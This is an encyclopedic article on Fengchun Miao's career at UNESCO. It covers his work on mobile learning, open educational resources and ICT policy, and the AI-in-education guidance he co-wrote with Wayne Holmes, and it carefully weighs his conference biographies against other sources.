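# Fengchun Miao: a career in UNESCO's work on technology and AI in education

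## Career in China, posts at UNESCO and present role

Fengchun Miao (苗逢春) is a Chinese education specialist who for more than a decade ran the team for digital technology in schools at UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. He wrote or directed UNESCO's guidance on artificial intelligence (AI) for policy-makers in 2021, its guidance on generative AI (AI that produces text or images on request, as ChatGPT does) in 2023, and two frameworks in 2024 that list what teachers and students should learn about AI. He also speaks at many education conferences.

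The conferences' web pages are the main public source on Miao's career. Most carry a short speaker biography, probably supplied by Miao or UNESCO, since organisers seldom write these themselves. The biographies agree on his earlier posts, and they match UNESCO's own papers where the two overlap. Their accounts of his achievements need more caution, and they conflict on his present job.

### What a chief of unit does at UNESCO

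UNESCO cannot pass laws for its member countries, and its guidance on AI is not binding. It can advise education ministries, host meetings where ministers discuss their policies, and train the officials who will write them. In a 2016 slide deck, *UNESCO's Work in ICT in Education Policy*, Miao listed the unit's work as high-level policy debates, analysis of trends, and help for countries with their national policies and master plans. (ICT is information and communication technology, and "ICT in education" was the usual name for the field before "digital learning" came into use.) By Miao's count, the work had already included more than 30 national workshops and the direct training of over 1,000 policymakers.

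A chief of unit holds a middle rank at UNESCO, below the director of a division and the assistant director-general for education, who runs the whole Education Sector under the director-general. The office code on Miao's 2016 slides, ED/PLS/ICT, stands for Education Sector, Division for Policies and Lifelong Learning Systems, Unit for ICT in Education. Hirebase's *Assistant Director-General for Education*, a job-board copy of the vacancy notice, describes the sector's top post as overseeing management of the entire education programme and requiring at least 15 years in senior positions. UNESCO's *Assistant Director-General for Education* (2026) offered it as a two-year renewable contract in Paris. In April, CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, reported that Chen Qun, a Chinese physicist and education specialist, had got the job.

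As a unit chief, Miao could influence UNESCO's education policy by drafting texts, finding outside experts and running workshops, but he never had the authority to decide it.

### Before UNESCO

Miao's biographies give him the title of doctor, but none includes a degree, a subject, a university or a year.

Miao's last job in China was as director-general of the National Research Centre for Computer Education, which belonged to the Ministry of Education. His work there served one of the largest school systems in the world. According to the Council of Europe's 2020 biography, *Fengchun Miao*, he was responsible for developing policy on ICT in education and for the ICT curriculum standards, which set out officially what pupils should learn in the subject. He also managed a national association for the use of ICT in schools.

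Two UNESCO publications provide a little evidence about this period beyond the biographies. *ICT in Teacher Education* (2007), from the agency's Bangkok office, collects case studies on countries including Bhutan, Malaysia and Nepal and on training programmes run by Microsoft and Intel. It has a chapter by "Feng-chun Miao" on China's ICT standards for teachers, published four years before he took over the Paris unit. UNESCO's later framework of AI competencies for teachers similarly sets out what teachers should be able to do with technology. Miao was also one of two peer reviewers of UNESCO's *ICT Transforming Education*, a regional guide that came out of a teacher-training project of the same Bangkok office. Outside experts often contribute chapters and review drafts, so neither credit shows that Miao held a post in Bangkok before the one in Paris.

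The University of Hong Kong's *AI Competencies for Schools and Higher Education Institutions* (2026), the web page for a keynote scheduled for 15 May 2026, makes much bolder claims about Miao's years in China. It describes him as the former director of a "national centre for digital learning", presumably the same computer-education centre under a more modern name. According to the page, he also led the introduction of AI into the Chinese school curriculum, and this helped build the AI skills behind China's recent boom in home-grown AI models.

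The first part of that claim is believable, because the official responsible for the ICT curriculum standards would have had a say in whether they included AI. But the 2026 biography is so far the only source for the claim. The 2020 biography covers the same job in some detail and mentions only ICT policy, ICT standards and the association, although Miao was by then leading UNESCO's programme on AI and had good reason to mention earlier work on the subject.

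The second part is much weaker. Miao took over the unit in Paris in 2011, so anything he added to the curriculum dates from before then, well over a decade before the models in question. A school course may have drawn some future engineers towards AI, but showing that it laid a foundation for an industry would require knowing how many schools taught the material and what the pupils went on to do. The biography gives neither.

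### Chief of unit in Paris

According to the University of Hong Kong, Miao became UNESCO's chief for technology in education in 2011. The University of Jordan's *Keynote Speakers*, a conference page from 2025, credits him with more than 14 years in a leading role, which also suggests a start in about 2011. The two texts may well share an origin, so their agreement is weak confirmation. He may have joined UNESCO earlier, since the biographies date only his time as chief. According to the Hong Kong page, he has also shaped global policy for 20 years, which would mean he began in about 2006, near the date of the Bangkok chapter and presumably before he worked in Paris.

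Two sources confirm that Miao was chief of UNESCO's Unit for ICT in Education. An evaluation for UNESCO's internal oversight service by two independent consultants, Ó Siochru and Attwell, lists him under that title in its reference group. The Council of Europe's biography gives the same title in 2020 and lists his duties as policy planning, AI, digital skills for teachers and students, mobile learning, "future e-schools", and open educational resources, which are teaching materials that anyone may legally use and adapt for free. Miao also ran the UNESCO prize for the use of ICT in education and coordinated work with other UN agencies.

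By February 2023 the unit had a new name that included AI, previously one item in its portfolio. SEAMEO's *Dr Fengchun Miao* (2023), a biography for a symposium of the Southeast Asian education ministers' organisation, lists him as chief of the Unit for Technology and Artificial Intelligence in Education. As far as the titles show, he had not changed jobs. AI competencies and ethical principles for AI now came first in the list of duties, and mobile learning and open resources had moved to the end. WISE's *Fengchun Miao*, a slightly later text from an education summit in Qatar, adds that he was the education sector's contact in UNESCO's internal taskforce on AI and in a working group on AI across the UN agencies.

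Miao kept a tie to Beijing Normal University throughout. His SEAMEO biography lists him as a professor there "on leave", while the University of Jordan and the University of Hong Kong both call him Professor in AI in Education at Beijing Normal, without "on leave". He may have returned to the post, or someone may have shortened the title.

### How far to trust the biographies

Small changes like this are hard to interpret because the biographies are copied for years. Hong Kong Polytechnic University's *Professor Fengchun Miao* reproduces the SEAMEO biography almost word for word. It advertises a talk that draws on UNESCO's 2023 guidance on generative AI, but its list of Miao's publications omits the guidance. The organisers evidently reused an old biography, so a job title on a conference page may date from well before the conference.

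Sources also give different counts of Miao's publications. SEAMEO calls him the leading author of more than 20 important UNESCO publications. WISE puts the figure at more than ten, although its text must be later because it mentions an event first held in 2023. The University of Jordan says he led more than 30 major reports. All three could be true, because "leading author" and "led" are different claims and none of the sources defines "important". The counts don't show how much of any given text Miao wrote himself.

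The number of countries also varies by source. SEAMEO credits him with training and technical advice on digital learning policy for more than 70 countries. The University of Jordan says that about 2,000 policymakers from 80 countries took part in his workshops. The University of Hong Kong links "more than 80 countries" to preparation for the disruption of COVID-19, and counts over 20,000 policymakers from more than 150 countries at the conferences and workshops he convened. The figure of 20,000 includes people who attended conferences and were not necessarily trained, so it does not mean that his training work had grown tenfold.

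The biographies also sometimes credit him with other people's decisions. SEAMEO lists among his achievements the "development and adoption" of the Beijing Consensus, a 2019 international statement on AI and education. A UNESCO official can organise the conference and prepare the draft, but the delegates decide whether to adopt it. The biographies are good evidence of which projects Miao worked on, but not of how much he contributed to each.

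### Where Miao works now

The University of Hong Kong describes Miao's present role inconsistently on the page for his May 2026 keynote. The heading lists him as chief of the Paris unit. The biography further down lists him as "Chief Education" of the UNESCO International Institute for STEM Education, or IISTEM, in Shanghai (STEM is science, technology, engineering and mathematics). The same sentence also lists him as UNESCO's chief for technology and AI in education since 2011. The heading could easily be out of date, since the page does not seem to have been checked closely. The abstract under Miao's name belongs to another speaker, Inge Molenaar.

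Shafika Isaacs, a South African specialist in digital learning, now has Miao's former job at UNESCO's Paris headquarters, or one very like it. eLearning Africa's *Shafika Isaacs* gives her title as chief of section for technology and AI in education, above a listing for her May 2025 session, though the organisers may have updated the title since. OEB's *Shafika Isaacs*, from another digital education conference, had the same title by November 2025, and Bett's *Shafika Isaacs*, from an education technology trade show, had it by March 2026. Unisa, the University of South Africa, describes her in 2026 as leading the section and overseeing Digital Learning Week, the annual UNESCO event that Miao launched.

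Judging by its work, the Section for Technology and Artificial Intelligence in Education appears to be the old unit with a new name and a new chief. eLearning Africa's *Michela Pagano* lists Pagano as a UNESCO project officer in the section, which is part of what is now the Future of Education and Innovation Division. Pagano helped to organise Mobile Learning Week, its successor Digital Learning Week and the international forums on AI and education, and also worked on the competency frameworks. The same projects feature prominently in Miao's own biographies.

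The contrary evidence is MENA HELF's *Dr. Fengchun Miao*, a page for a higher-education conference in Dubai at the end of September 2026, which describes him as still in charge in Paris. However, the page mentions nothing later than 2022. It looks like another reused old biography, and is weak evidence of where Miao was working in 2026.

The change in Paris may have come in two steps. A 2025 University of Jordan page still lists Miao at headquarters, but with a different title, "Lead, AI and Futures of Education". If that is accurate, he gave up the unit before he left for Shanghai, and Isaacs could have taken over then. No other biography gives this title, so the sequence is only a reasonable guess.

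UNESCO announced the institute in November 2023 and inaugurated it in September 2025, according to Wang's China Daily report, *UNESCO inaugurates STEM education institute in Shanghai* (2025). It is the first Category 1 institute in the Asia-Pacific region. Category 1 institutes are part of UNESCO, so Miao could move there without leaving the agency. *Institute to boost STEM education* (Wang, 2026) reports that the institute formally began operations on 14 May 2026, when its governing board first met. That was the day before the Hong Kong keynote, which may be why the two titles got mixed up. The institute's mandate runs from early childhood to adulthood, and its planned work includes curriculum development, teacher training and policy advice, all of which Miao had done in Beijing or Paris. UNESCO credits Chen Qun, the new assistant director-general, with a key role in setting the institute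 up.

Miao has probably handed over the Paris team and become head of education at IISTEM. The handover is fairly certain, since several organisations give Isaacs the Paris title. The only evidence for the Shanghai post is one line in a carelessly assembled page, and Wang's report on the start of operations does not mention Miao. In his slides for the Hong Kong keynote, *Human-centred AI competency development*, Miao (2026) signed himself "Fengchun Miao, UNESCO", which would be correct whether he was working in Paris or Shanghai.

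## Mobile learning, open educational resources and digital policy

When Miao took over the Paris unit in 2011, it worked mostly on mobile phones, free textbooks, and ministries' plans for putting computers and internet connections into schools.

### From Mobile Learning Week to Digital Learning Week

UNESCO held its first Mobile Learning Week in Paris from 12 to 16 December 2011, in partnership with the phone maker Nokia. The event included a meeting of experts, followed by a public symposium. The Fonecast's *UNESCO Mobile Learning Week starts in Paris* reported a guest list of about 200 officials, industry experts and practitioners.

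The argument for using phones in education was that so many people had them. In its announcement, UNESCO (2011) gave a figure of over 5.3 billion mobile subscribers, or about 90% of the world's population. (The world had about seven billion people, so the 90% probably refers to people within range of a network.) Teachers in remote parts of Mozambique were already taking distance courses by phone, and girls in Pakistan and women in Niger were using phones to learn to read. But very few countries had a policy on phones in education, and UNESCO wanted to advise governments on writing one.

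*S. Boyera Keynotes at UNESCO 1st Mobile Learning Week* (Boyera, 2011), a blog post by the opening speaker, gives a franker account. Boyera enjoyed the experts' meeting but doubted that regions with such different schools and technology could agree on one approach. Most attendees liked the idea of using local developers instead of Western companies, but the vendors did not. The first day of the symposium disappointed Boyera because speakers were still debating whether technology could improve education, as they had at the start of the century, although teachers and most students already carried phones. Boyera thought the useful question was how to teach with them.

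UNESCO had picked Mexico, Nigeria, Senegal and Pakistan for follow-up work. It later drew lessons from the four projects in a report, *Supporting Teachers with Mobile Technology*, and MENA HELF lists Miao as the leading author.

The biographies also credit Miao with the event itself. According to MENA HELF, he launched it and organised it for nine years, while the University of Jordan says he organised it for twelve. Neither Boyera nor the 2011 announcement names him, but his unit would naturally have been responsible for it.

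Phones gradually dropped out of the programme. The 2018 edition was about digital skills, and ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, listed preparing people for jobs in the digital economy and closing gender gaps among the aims. In September 2023 UNESCO replaced the event with Digital Learning Week. The themes of the first edition were public platforms for digital learning and generative AI, according to Beijing Normal University's *Digital Learning Week*. AI soon became the main subject, and at the 2025 event ministers held a roundtable on its place in education (Polya-Vitry, 2025, *UK Minister joins UNESCO Digital Learning Week events in Paris*).

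UNESCO scheduled the 2026 Digital Learning Week for 8 to 11 September and, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UNESCO’s 2026 Digital Learning Week to Take Place in Paris*, devoted the whole week to education in the age of AI. Citing UNESCO's website, 穆 (2026) reported in China Education Daily, in *联合国教科文组织在数字学习周发布《部长声明》*, that ministers or delegates of 23 countries adopted a statement there on safeguarding education as a common good. Panamá América's *Países de Unesco se comprometen a vigilar el uso de IA* (2026), a news agency story from the opening day, put the number at 25, including Brazil, Egypt, Honduras and the United Kingdom. The lower figure is probably right because it came later and from UNESCO.

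The ministers agreed on eight priorities:

- AI systems in schools should be open to audit and should let schools move their data elsewhere.
- Learners and teachers should learn to use AI critically.
- Training for teachers should come before the development and use of AI, as a condition for both.
- AI for children should suit their age and development.
- Governments should control how companies and schools handle educational data, including data that AI systems derive about pupils.
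- Designers should cater for different languages and abilities.
- Governments should try to work out the full cost before adopting a system, including exchange-rate risk and the expense of leaving it later.
- They should build up the expertise to evaluate and monitor AI systems, and stop using them where necessary.

In 2011 UNESCO and a phone company encouraged ministries to take up a technology they were neglecting. Fifteen years later ministers were setting conditions for one already in their schools, and UNESCO was still working on the details. On 17 September Downes (2026) drew attention in *Global consultation on education in the age of AI* to a set of UNESCO background papers open for comment until 15 October. Their themes included education as a common good, age-appropriate AI and the total cost of ownership. The overlap with the statement suggests that it and the consultation are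 related, though Downes does not connect them.

None of these accounts mentions Miao. Shafika Isaacs now oversees the event.

### The Qingdao Declaration

From 23 to 25 May 2015, UNESCO and China's education ministry held a conference in Qingdao, China, on how technology could help achieve Sustainable Development Goal 4. The goal, one of a set the UN was then preparing for 2030, calls for inclusive and equitable education of good quality and lifelong learning opportunities for all.

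Education ministers endorsed the Qingdao Declaration, along with senior officials, UN agencies, teachers' organisations, civil society groups, academics and companies. Its most concrete commitment was that by 2030 every child should have a connected device and a suitable digital learning environment, whatever their sex, disability, income or place of residence. The signatories also backed open educational resources, recognition for online study, and better monitoring and evaluation.

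Miao's biography for MENA HELF lists the declaration's "development and adoption" among his achievements, though it was delegates who adopted it, as with the Beijing Consensus.

Such a declaration has no legal force, and progress on its promise of devices has been slow. In mid-2021, when COVID-19 was still keeping many schools closed, about 826 million learners, half of those who could not attend in person, had no computer at home, and 706 million had no internet at home. In 2022, 89% of people in Europe were online, against 21% of women in low-income countries. These figures show that the goal was still far off about halfway to the deadline. They don't measure the declaration's own effect, since nobody knows how many children would have had devices without it.

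### Open educational resources

Miao's contribution is easier to see in the work on open educational resources (OER), because his name is on the title pages. In 2012 a world congress in Paris urged governments to release teaching materials developed with public money as OER. *Open Educational Resources* (Miao, Mishra and McGreal, 2016) collected 15 case studies of what had happened since. UNESCO published the book with the Commonwealth of Learning, an intergovernmental body that promotes distance education. Miao co-edited the book, co-wrote its introduction and conclusions and, according to the acknowledgements, helped to conceive it.

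The editors began by explaining that teaching material anyone can read online is not necessarily open, because copyright covers it automatically in nearly every country. A teacher in another country may translate it, update it or hand out an edited copy only if the owner has attached an open licence, and many owners don't attach one because they don't know the law. Governments can require open licences for materials they pay for. The editors divided the rest of their argument, about whether governments should do so, into policy, costs and transformation.

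By November 2015, they counted more than 70 OER policies in a public register, most of which had not been studied. Few countries had a defined national policy. In a foreword, Asha Kanwar, then president of the Commonwealth of Learning, called national progress modest and blamed resistance from publishers, policy-makers and teachers. She thought legislation might work better than executive orders because it is more likely to survive a change of government.

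Supporters of open educational resources (OER) argue that schools and universities can save money by reusing a textbook instead of commissioning or buying a new one. Someone still has to write the first version, adapt it to the local curriculum and host it, so the saving depends on how many people share it. Miao and colleagues accepted earlier writers' criticism that the OER movement had produced little hard data on savings, and offered the case studies as a start.

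"Transformation", the most speculative of the three, was the hope that teachers who could rework their materials would also begin to teach differently, with students contributing to those materials. The editors posed this as a question and asked whether more modest expectations would be wiser.

Critics also doubted the quality of free materials. Publishers edit and check their textbooks, and one critic had argued that peer review of free materials could not keep up with the volume. The editors replied that the teachers using a resource are probably its best judges, and pointed to other safeguards, such as the host institution's reputation and a checklist of 18 criteria from the Commonwealth of Learning's office in New Delhi. But they conceded that teachers with little training often cannot judge whether a resource will work in class. This concession is serious because places short of trained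 teachers are often short of textbooks too.

Three years later Miao, Mishra and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines on the development of open educational resources policies*, turned to how a government should write such a policy. The four authors were Miao, Sanjaya Mishra, Dominic Orr and Ben Janssen, with Miao and Mishra also acting as editors. Demirbağ and Sezgin (2021), in *Book Review*, went through the text chapter by chapter. After an introduction to OER, it takes the official through six steps:

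1. **Decide what the policy is for.** The official lists the main problems of the country's education system, such as poor access or unequal treatment of girls, and works out which of them OER could help to solve.
2. **Set its scope.** This means choosing the level of government or institution at which the policy will apply, the parts of the education system it will cover, and any rules it will require.
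3. **Find the gaps.** The official checks what the people involved already know about OER, how schools get their learning materials, which technical or legal barriers stand in the way, and what training teachers need.
4. **Draft a masterplan.** Its main elements include an open licensing framework, a place for OER in the curriculum and a procedure for checking quality.
5. **Plan the implementation.** The plan assigns money and responsibilities, sets up a body to run the policy, and arranges for exchanges with other countries.
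6. **Launch the policy.** The official obtains approval at a high level and explains the aims and the plan to those who will have to carry them out.

Each chapter ends with tasks, so an official who completes them all has the outline of a policy. Demirbağ and Sezgin considered this one of the main strengths of the guidelines, though they warned that newcomers to OER could find a first reading difficult.

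Antigua and Barbuda, a small Caribbean country, is an example of the choice in the second step. Its government put open licensing into its policy on ICT in education. The guidelines also allow governments to put OER provisions into a separate masterplan or into strategies across several sectors. In the 2016 foreword, Kanwar cited the country as a case where OER had improved learning and encouraged new teaching methods, but gave no figures. The policy predates the guidelines, so it cannot be a result of them.

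One tangible result of the wider movement is the Global Digital Library, which UNESCO supports with Norway's aid agency and other partners. It offers more than 10,000 free digital storybooks in over 100 languages, a real gain for children whose languages commercial publishers neglect. It is unclear how much Miao's policy work contributed to this gain.

### Advice on national plans

UNESCO's advisory work extended beyond OER policies. In 2022 it published *Guidelines for ICT in Education Policies and Masterplans*, and according to MENA HELF, Miao was the leading author. Such a masterplan covers devices, internet access, learning materials and training for a whole school system.

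Miao described his approach to such planning in a 2024 text written with a UNESCO colleague. A ministry should first measure what it already has, such as the number of devices per student, the share of schools with a reliable connection and the proportion of teachers with basic digital skills. It should then consider cheap tools before new ones, since ordinary video-conferencing software may serve a poor school system better than the latest AI product. Officials should check, with help from independent researchers, whether commercial products are safe, affordable and accessible to pupils with disabilities, what they will cost in the long term, and whether a ministry can adapt or upgrade them later.

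During the COVID-19 school closures, Miao's advice was for teachers as well as ministries. His biography for MENA HELF lists a guide for teachers on effective distance learning among the publications he led. Distance learning could not reach everyone. Hundreds of millions of pupils lacked a computer or internet at home, and 40% of poorer countries gave disadvantaged learners no specific support when they moved lessons online.

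Miao also ran the UNESCO prize for the use of ICT in education. The prize recognises other people's projects, so the winners' successes are weak evidence of his own.

The public record of this advisory work has many figures on its reach but almost none on its results. The figures include counts of countries and trainees, and the University of Jordan says that ten of the reports Miao led were among UNESCO's 50 most downloaded. The downloads suggest that people wanted the advice. Showing that it worked would require comparing schools before and after a ministry adopted a plan, or comparing countries that took the advice with similar ones that did not. None of Miao's biographies cites a study of either kind.

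UNESCO's 2023 Global Education Monitoring Report, *Technology in Education: A Tool on Whose Terms?*, found little robust evidence that digital technology adds value in education. It estimated that providing basic offline digital learning in low-income countries and connecting all schools in lower-middle-income countries would cost $21 billion a year in initial spending from 2024 to 2030, plus $12 billion a year in running costs. This would increase these countries' education funding gap by half. The initial purchase is typically a quarter or less of the eventual cost, so a ministry that budgets only for devices will run short. The report also linked more screen time among children aged 2 to 17 with lower well-being, although this does not prove that screens are the cause.

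Miao accepted much of this. In the 2024 text, he and his colleague used the report's cost estimates to argue for caution, since money for digital education might otherwise pay for toilets, desks or safe classrooms. They wanted governments to fund the human side of education properly before turning to technology, and rejected the idea that technology alone could make up for a shortage of qualified teachers. They still thought governments should provide digital learning, because leaving it to those who can afford it would disadvantage poorer pupils further. They also wrote that there was very little robust evidence that AI, by then the main work of Miao's unit, benefited education.

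## UNESCO's guidance on AI in education, written with Wayne Holmes

### The Beijing Consensus

UNESCO's first international statement on AI in education came out of a conference in Beijing from 16 to 18 May 2019. UNESCO, its Chinese national committee, China's education ministry and the Beijing city government organised the conference, according to Zhang (2019), in *Integration of AI with education advocated*. About 50 ministers and vice-ministers attended, with about 500 other representatives of governments, UN agencies, universities, companies and civil society. The participants adopted the statement themselves, so it is the conference's position rather than a decision by UNESCO's member states as a body.

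UNESCO's *Beijing Consensus on artificial intelligence and education* (2019) has 44 numbered paragraphs, most of them recommendations to governments. The wording is mild, saying that governments should "consider implementing" the recommendations in accordance with their own laws and policies, but the delegates were firm that machines cannot displace teachers. Governments should plan AI as part of education policy as a whole, weigh its cost against other priorities, and try tools out in schools before spreading them widely. They should also pass data protection laws, prepare teachers to work with AI, and make sure that it does not widen the gap between those who have digital technology and those who don't.

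They were otherwise keen on the technology. They committed themselves to the "systematic integration of AI and education" and wanted countries to train "a massive pool of local AI professionals". Yet they also noted that systematic studies of AI's effects in education were lacking. They called for pilot projects to address this, which fits awkwardly with committing to integration before the results were in.

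The document does not name a drafter, but it lists Miao's email address as the contact. According to his biography at Hong Kong Polytechnic University, he led the organisation of this conference and of three more on AI and education, one a year until 2022. In the Consensus, the delegates also invited UNESCO's director-general to develop guidelines for policy-makers, which became the next task for Miao's unit.

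### Wayne Holmes and the 2021 guidance

Miao wrote those guidelines with Wayne Holmes, a researcher on AI in education at University College London who had previously worked at Nesta, a British innovation foundation. In 2018 Holmes and his co-authors complained that "virtually no research has been undertaken" on the ethical issues specific to AI in education, and that nobody had agreed guidelines or enacted regulations to deal with them. They also found little robust evidence that commercial tutoring software was as effective as its developers claimed.

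*AI and education* (Miao, Holmes and colleagues, 2021) quotes the complaint about ethics and relies on Holmes's other work throughout. According to the acknowledgements, Miao and Holmes devised the framework and were the main authors. The other two authors, Ronghuai Huang and Hui Zhang, worked at Beijing Normal University, where Miao is a professor. Seven UNESCO specialists commented on the text, and five outside experts contributed, including Shafika Isaacs, who now runs the Paris team. The Weidong Group, a Chinese company, paid for the publication.

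The guidance covers AI for running schools, for learning and assessment, and for helping teachers. Its fullest example is the intelligent tutoring system, the most common kind of educational AI at the time, with more than 60 commercial systems available. These systems take pupils step by step through structured subjects such as mathematics. They use each pupil's answers to estimate what the pupil has understood, then adjust the difficulty of the next exercise and offer hints.

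Miao and colleagues accepted that some systems built by researchers compared well with whole-class teaching, but they thought "personalised learning" was a misleading name for what most of these products offered. The software varied the route through the material, but every pupil still had to learn the same prescribed content. It also kept teachers at their desks watching a screen of pupils' results. One research team had tackled this with smart glasses that showed the teacher each pupil's mistakes or inattention above the pupil's head. Miao and colleagues admired the engineering but pointed out that the glasses addressed a problem created by another use of AI and raised questions about privacy.

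Students who disliked spending hours in front of a computer walked out in protest against Summit Learning, a tutoring system developed by Facebook engineers and used in around 400 schools. They said it had removed much of the human contact they needed to learn to think critically. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, which funded the project, disputed this.

The guidance warns just as strongly about software that marks essays. Such programs could reward long sentences that made no sense, and some were biased against minority students. Marking is tedious, but it is also one of a teacher's best chances to find out what students understand, and a school that automates it may lose that chance. The guidance, published more than a year before ChatGPT was released, also warns that students could hand in essays written by AI, which would probably be very hard to detect.

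The most alarming case was the surveillance of pupils. Some schools installed cameras above the blackboard to detect seven emotional states in pupils' faces and alert the teacher when a child seemed distracted. Pupils became anxious and changed how they behaved. Other schools tried headbands that measured brain activity, although neuroscientists doubted the developers' claims that these improved learning. In October 2019 the Chinese authorities began requiring parental consent and encrypted data, which stopped both practices in China's schools, at least for a time.

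These examples lead to fairly cautious recommendations. A government should choose AI tools to meet local needs rather than follow the market, and should compare benefits with risks before adopting any of them widely. It should first check whether it has the internet connections, data and skilled staff a system needs. Teachers, students and parents should be able to see and audit how schools collect and analyse data about them. Where possible, countries should adapt open-source tools to their own languages and cultures. The overarching principle is "humanistic", meaning that people should control AI and use it to strengthen the abilities of students and teachers.

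The guidance reprints much of the Beijing Consensus in boxes beside a main text that is strikingly different in tone. In one box the delegates recommend AI platforms as a key technology for lifelong learning. On the same page, the main text says that no commercial AI companion for lifelong learning exists and that there is little research on the idea. The "massive pool" of AI professionals has become "a pool", which may be only copy-editing but suits the new text. Holmes probably supplied much of the scepticism, since many of the critical passages cite his work. But it was Miao's text as well, and he later repeated some of the same doubts in public.

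The chapter on the technology aged quickly. Miao and colleagues wrote that AI was worse at conversation than a two-year-old, and they passed on suggestions that progress might soon level off. They were still waiting for "the next big breakthrough". OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by 2026 nobody could defend any of these judgements. The argument about evidence has held up better, because a more capable system does not necessarily teach better, and schools still have to find out whether it does.

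### Miao's explanation in Shanghai

Days before ChatGPT came out, Miao explained the 2021 guidance in a talk for East China Normal University in Shanghai. The university's English text, *ICI International Conference║Report Shared by UNESCO Feng Chunmiao* (Miao, 2022), is a rough translation that gets his name wrong. It refers several times to UNESCO's "four societies", evidently a mistranslation of the agency's four aims of education: learning to know, to do, to live together and to be.

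Miao told the audience that most education policy-makers did not understand AI or its uses in schools well enough. The guidance was meant to teach them the essentials, and his unit was following it up with workshops. That year the unit had held one for about ten Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America and another for about eight Arabic-speaking countries, and it was planning a third in French. Miao also said that one of the main challenges was the scarcity of evidence that AI is effective in teaching.

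In the rest of the talk, Miao set out a position he called "digital humanism". He said that economic organisations such as the OECD tend to treat people as human resources for growth, whereas UNESCO should value them first for their own sake and choose technology accordingly. He did not want this to become a narrow human-centredness that benefits people entirely at the environment's expense. He also worried that algorithms were starting to generate knowledge on their own, which he called "dehumanized knowledge production". Within weeks of the talk, millions of students had a tool that could write their essays, which gave his unit a new subject to work on.

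### The 2023 guidance on generative AI

UNESCO published its guidance on generative AI on 7 September 2023, during the first Digital Learning Week. In a survey of more than 450 schools and universities, UNESCO (2023) had found that fewer than 10% had a policy or formal guidance on generative AI. It also complained that a new textbook needed more authorisations than an AI tool to enter a classroom.

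*Guidance for Generative AI in Education and Research* (Miao and Holmes, 2023) explains how the models work and then discusses eight controversies around them. Several concern who gains and who loses. Countries and people without data and computing power fall further behind, which Miao and Holmes call digital poverty. The models learn mostly from material put online in richer countries, so they reproduce the values dominant there. They also repeat the most common views in that material, which can narrow the range of opinion that students meet and further marginalize minority voices.

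Other controversies concern the law and the reliability of the models' output. Developers had used people's work without their consent and released new models faster than governments could write rules. Nobody could fully explain why a model gave a particular answer. Generated text was spreading across the internet, where students might take it for reliable knowledge and developers might train later models on it. Deepfakes, which are convincing fake images, recordings or videos of real people, were becoming easier to make.

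The remaining controversy was that the models did not understand the real world. They had learned patterns in text without making observations or doing experiments, so the authors thought they could not produce genuinely new knowledge about it. This is the most clearly outdated part of the 2023 text, since by 2026 AI systems were producing new results in mathematics and science, whether or not they understood them. The accompanying practical warning still holds, because models continue to state falsehoods fluently and beginners have difficulty noticing them.

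For governments, the guidance sets out seven steps:

1. Adopt a general data protection law, or join an international or regional one.
2. Adopt and fund a strategy on AI that covers the whole of government.
3. Put specific rules on the ethics of AI into force.
4. Adjust copyright law, or enforce it, to deal with AI-generated content.
5. Draw up a regulatory framework for generative AI itself.
6. Train people to use generative AI properly in education and research.
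7. Consider what it will mean for education and research in the long run.

Only the last two are mainly matters for an education ministry. The others need a parliament, a data protection authority or a ministry of justice, so the plan is thorough but hard to carry out for the officials most likely to read it.

The guidance then divides the duties among four groups. Governments should coordinate the ministries involved, classify AI systems by risk, protect personal data and set an age limit. Providers, the companies that offer the tools, should use lawful and trustworthy data, label generated content, and give users a way to complain and obtain a remedy. Before adopting a tool, schools and universities should check whether it suits their students' age and how it may affect the students' well-being over time. Individual users should know the terms they have accepted, use the tools ethically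 and report unlawful ones.

This arrangement rightly gives most of the responsibility to governments and companies, because a teacher cannot inspect a model's training data. Schools still have a harder job than it may seem, because few have anyone who could audit an algorithm. In practice, they will depend on a ministry or an independent body to do it.

Miao and Holmes also discussed what they called EdGPT, general models trained further on educational material such as curriculum content and examples of good teaching. Developers hope this training will make the models' answers more accurate and better suited to pupils. One early example was EduChat, from the university in Shanghai where Miao had spoken the year before. Such a model can still inherit the biases of the general model it is built on, and better knowledge of the curriculum would not by itself show that pupils learn more.

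### The age limit of 13

The age limit attracted the most attention, but accounts of it differ. UNESCO announced that the guidance set an age limit of 13 for using AI tools in the classroom. UN News' *UNESCO calls for regulations on AI use in schools* referred more cautiously to "considering" such a limit. The catalogue summary of the guidance describes a narrower age limit, for independent conversations with generative AI platforms.

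A ban on classroom use would stop a primary school teacher from showing ten-year-olds how a chatbot gets things wrong, while a limit on independent conversations would allow that lesson but keep the children from chatting with the system alone.

Miao and Holmes reasoned that companies had designed most of these tools for adults, and that children might meet unsuitable content or be misled. They set the minimum age at 13, which was already the threshold in American law on children's online data and in ChatGPT's terms of use. Those terms also required parental permission for anyone under 18. Some commentators considered 13 too young, and European data protection law uses 16 as its default age for consent to online services. Countries were to debate the right age in public but set it no lower than 13. The number therefore came from existing rules about data and consent, and no study had shown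 that children can use a chatbot safely from that age.

The age limit is hard to enforce because a child can type in a false date of birth. Miao and Holmes anticipated this. They asked countries to decide whether self-reported age was good enough, and to make providers responsible for checking age and parents for supervising younger children. This does not solve the problem, since stricter checks usually mean collecting more personal data, which the guidance is also meant to limit. The best defence of the rule is that a school can apply it without new technology, by not setting young pupils homework that requires them to use a chatbot alone.

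### Designing one use of AI

The last part of the guidance contains tables for planning particular uses of AI, which Miao and Holmes describe as potential but unproven. One row, for researchers, considers AI as an adviser on research outlines. It first says that the use might suit fields with well-structured knowledge, then lists what the researcher should get from it, such as research questions and a suitable method. The next entry covers the choice of tool, which depends on which tools are available locally and how reliable they are.

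The row then says that the researcher must already understand the topic in outline and be able to check the answers, especially for references to papers that do not exist. The researcher has to supply the problem, the context and the intended audience, and might ask for ten possible research questions ranked by importance to the field. The row ends with the risks that the model may invent sources and that a junior researcher who copies its outline loses the chance to learn by trial and error.

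Someone who works through the row has to decide what the person will do before turning to the machine. This is a useful discipline for teachers too, and it makes human agency, people's capacity to think and choose for themselves, more concrete than the chapters on principle do. The row includes no evidence that the resulting outlines are any better.

### Who wrote it, and whose opinions it contains

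The catalogue entry lists Fengchun Miao and Wayne Holmes as authors and UNESCO as corporate author. The notice for *Guía para la IA Generativa en la educación y la investigación* (2023) in UVaDoc, a Spanish university repository, copies the two names and marks each as "author". According to the acknowledgements, Miao led the drafting under the leadership of Stefania Giannini, then assistant director-general for education, and Sobhi Tawil, a UNESCO director. Holmes is thanked for his part. The two accounts are compatible, but neither shows who wrote which passage.

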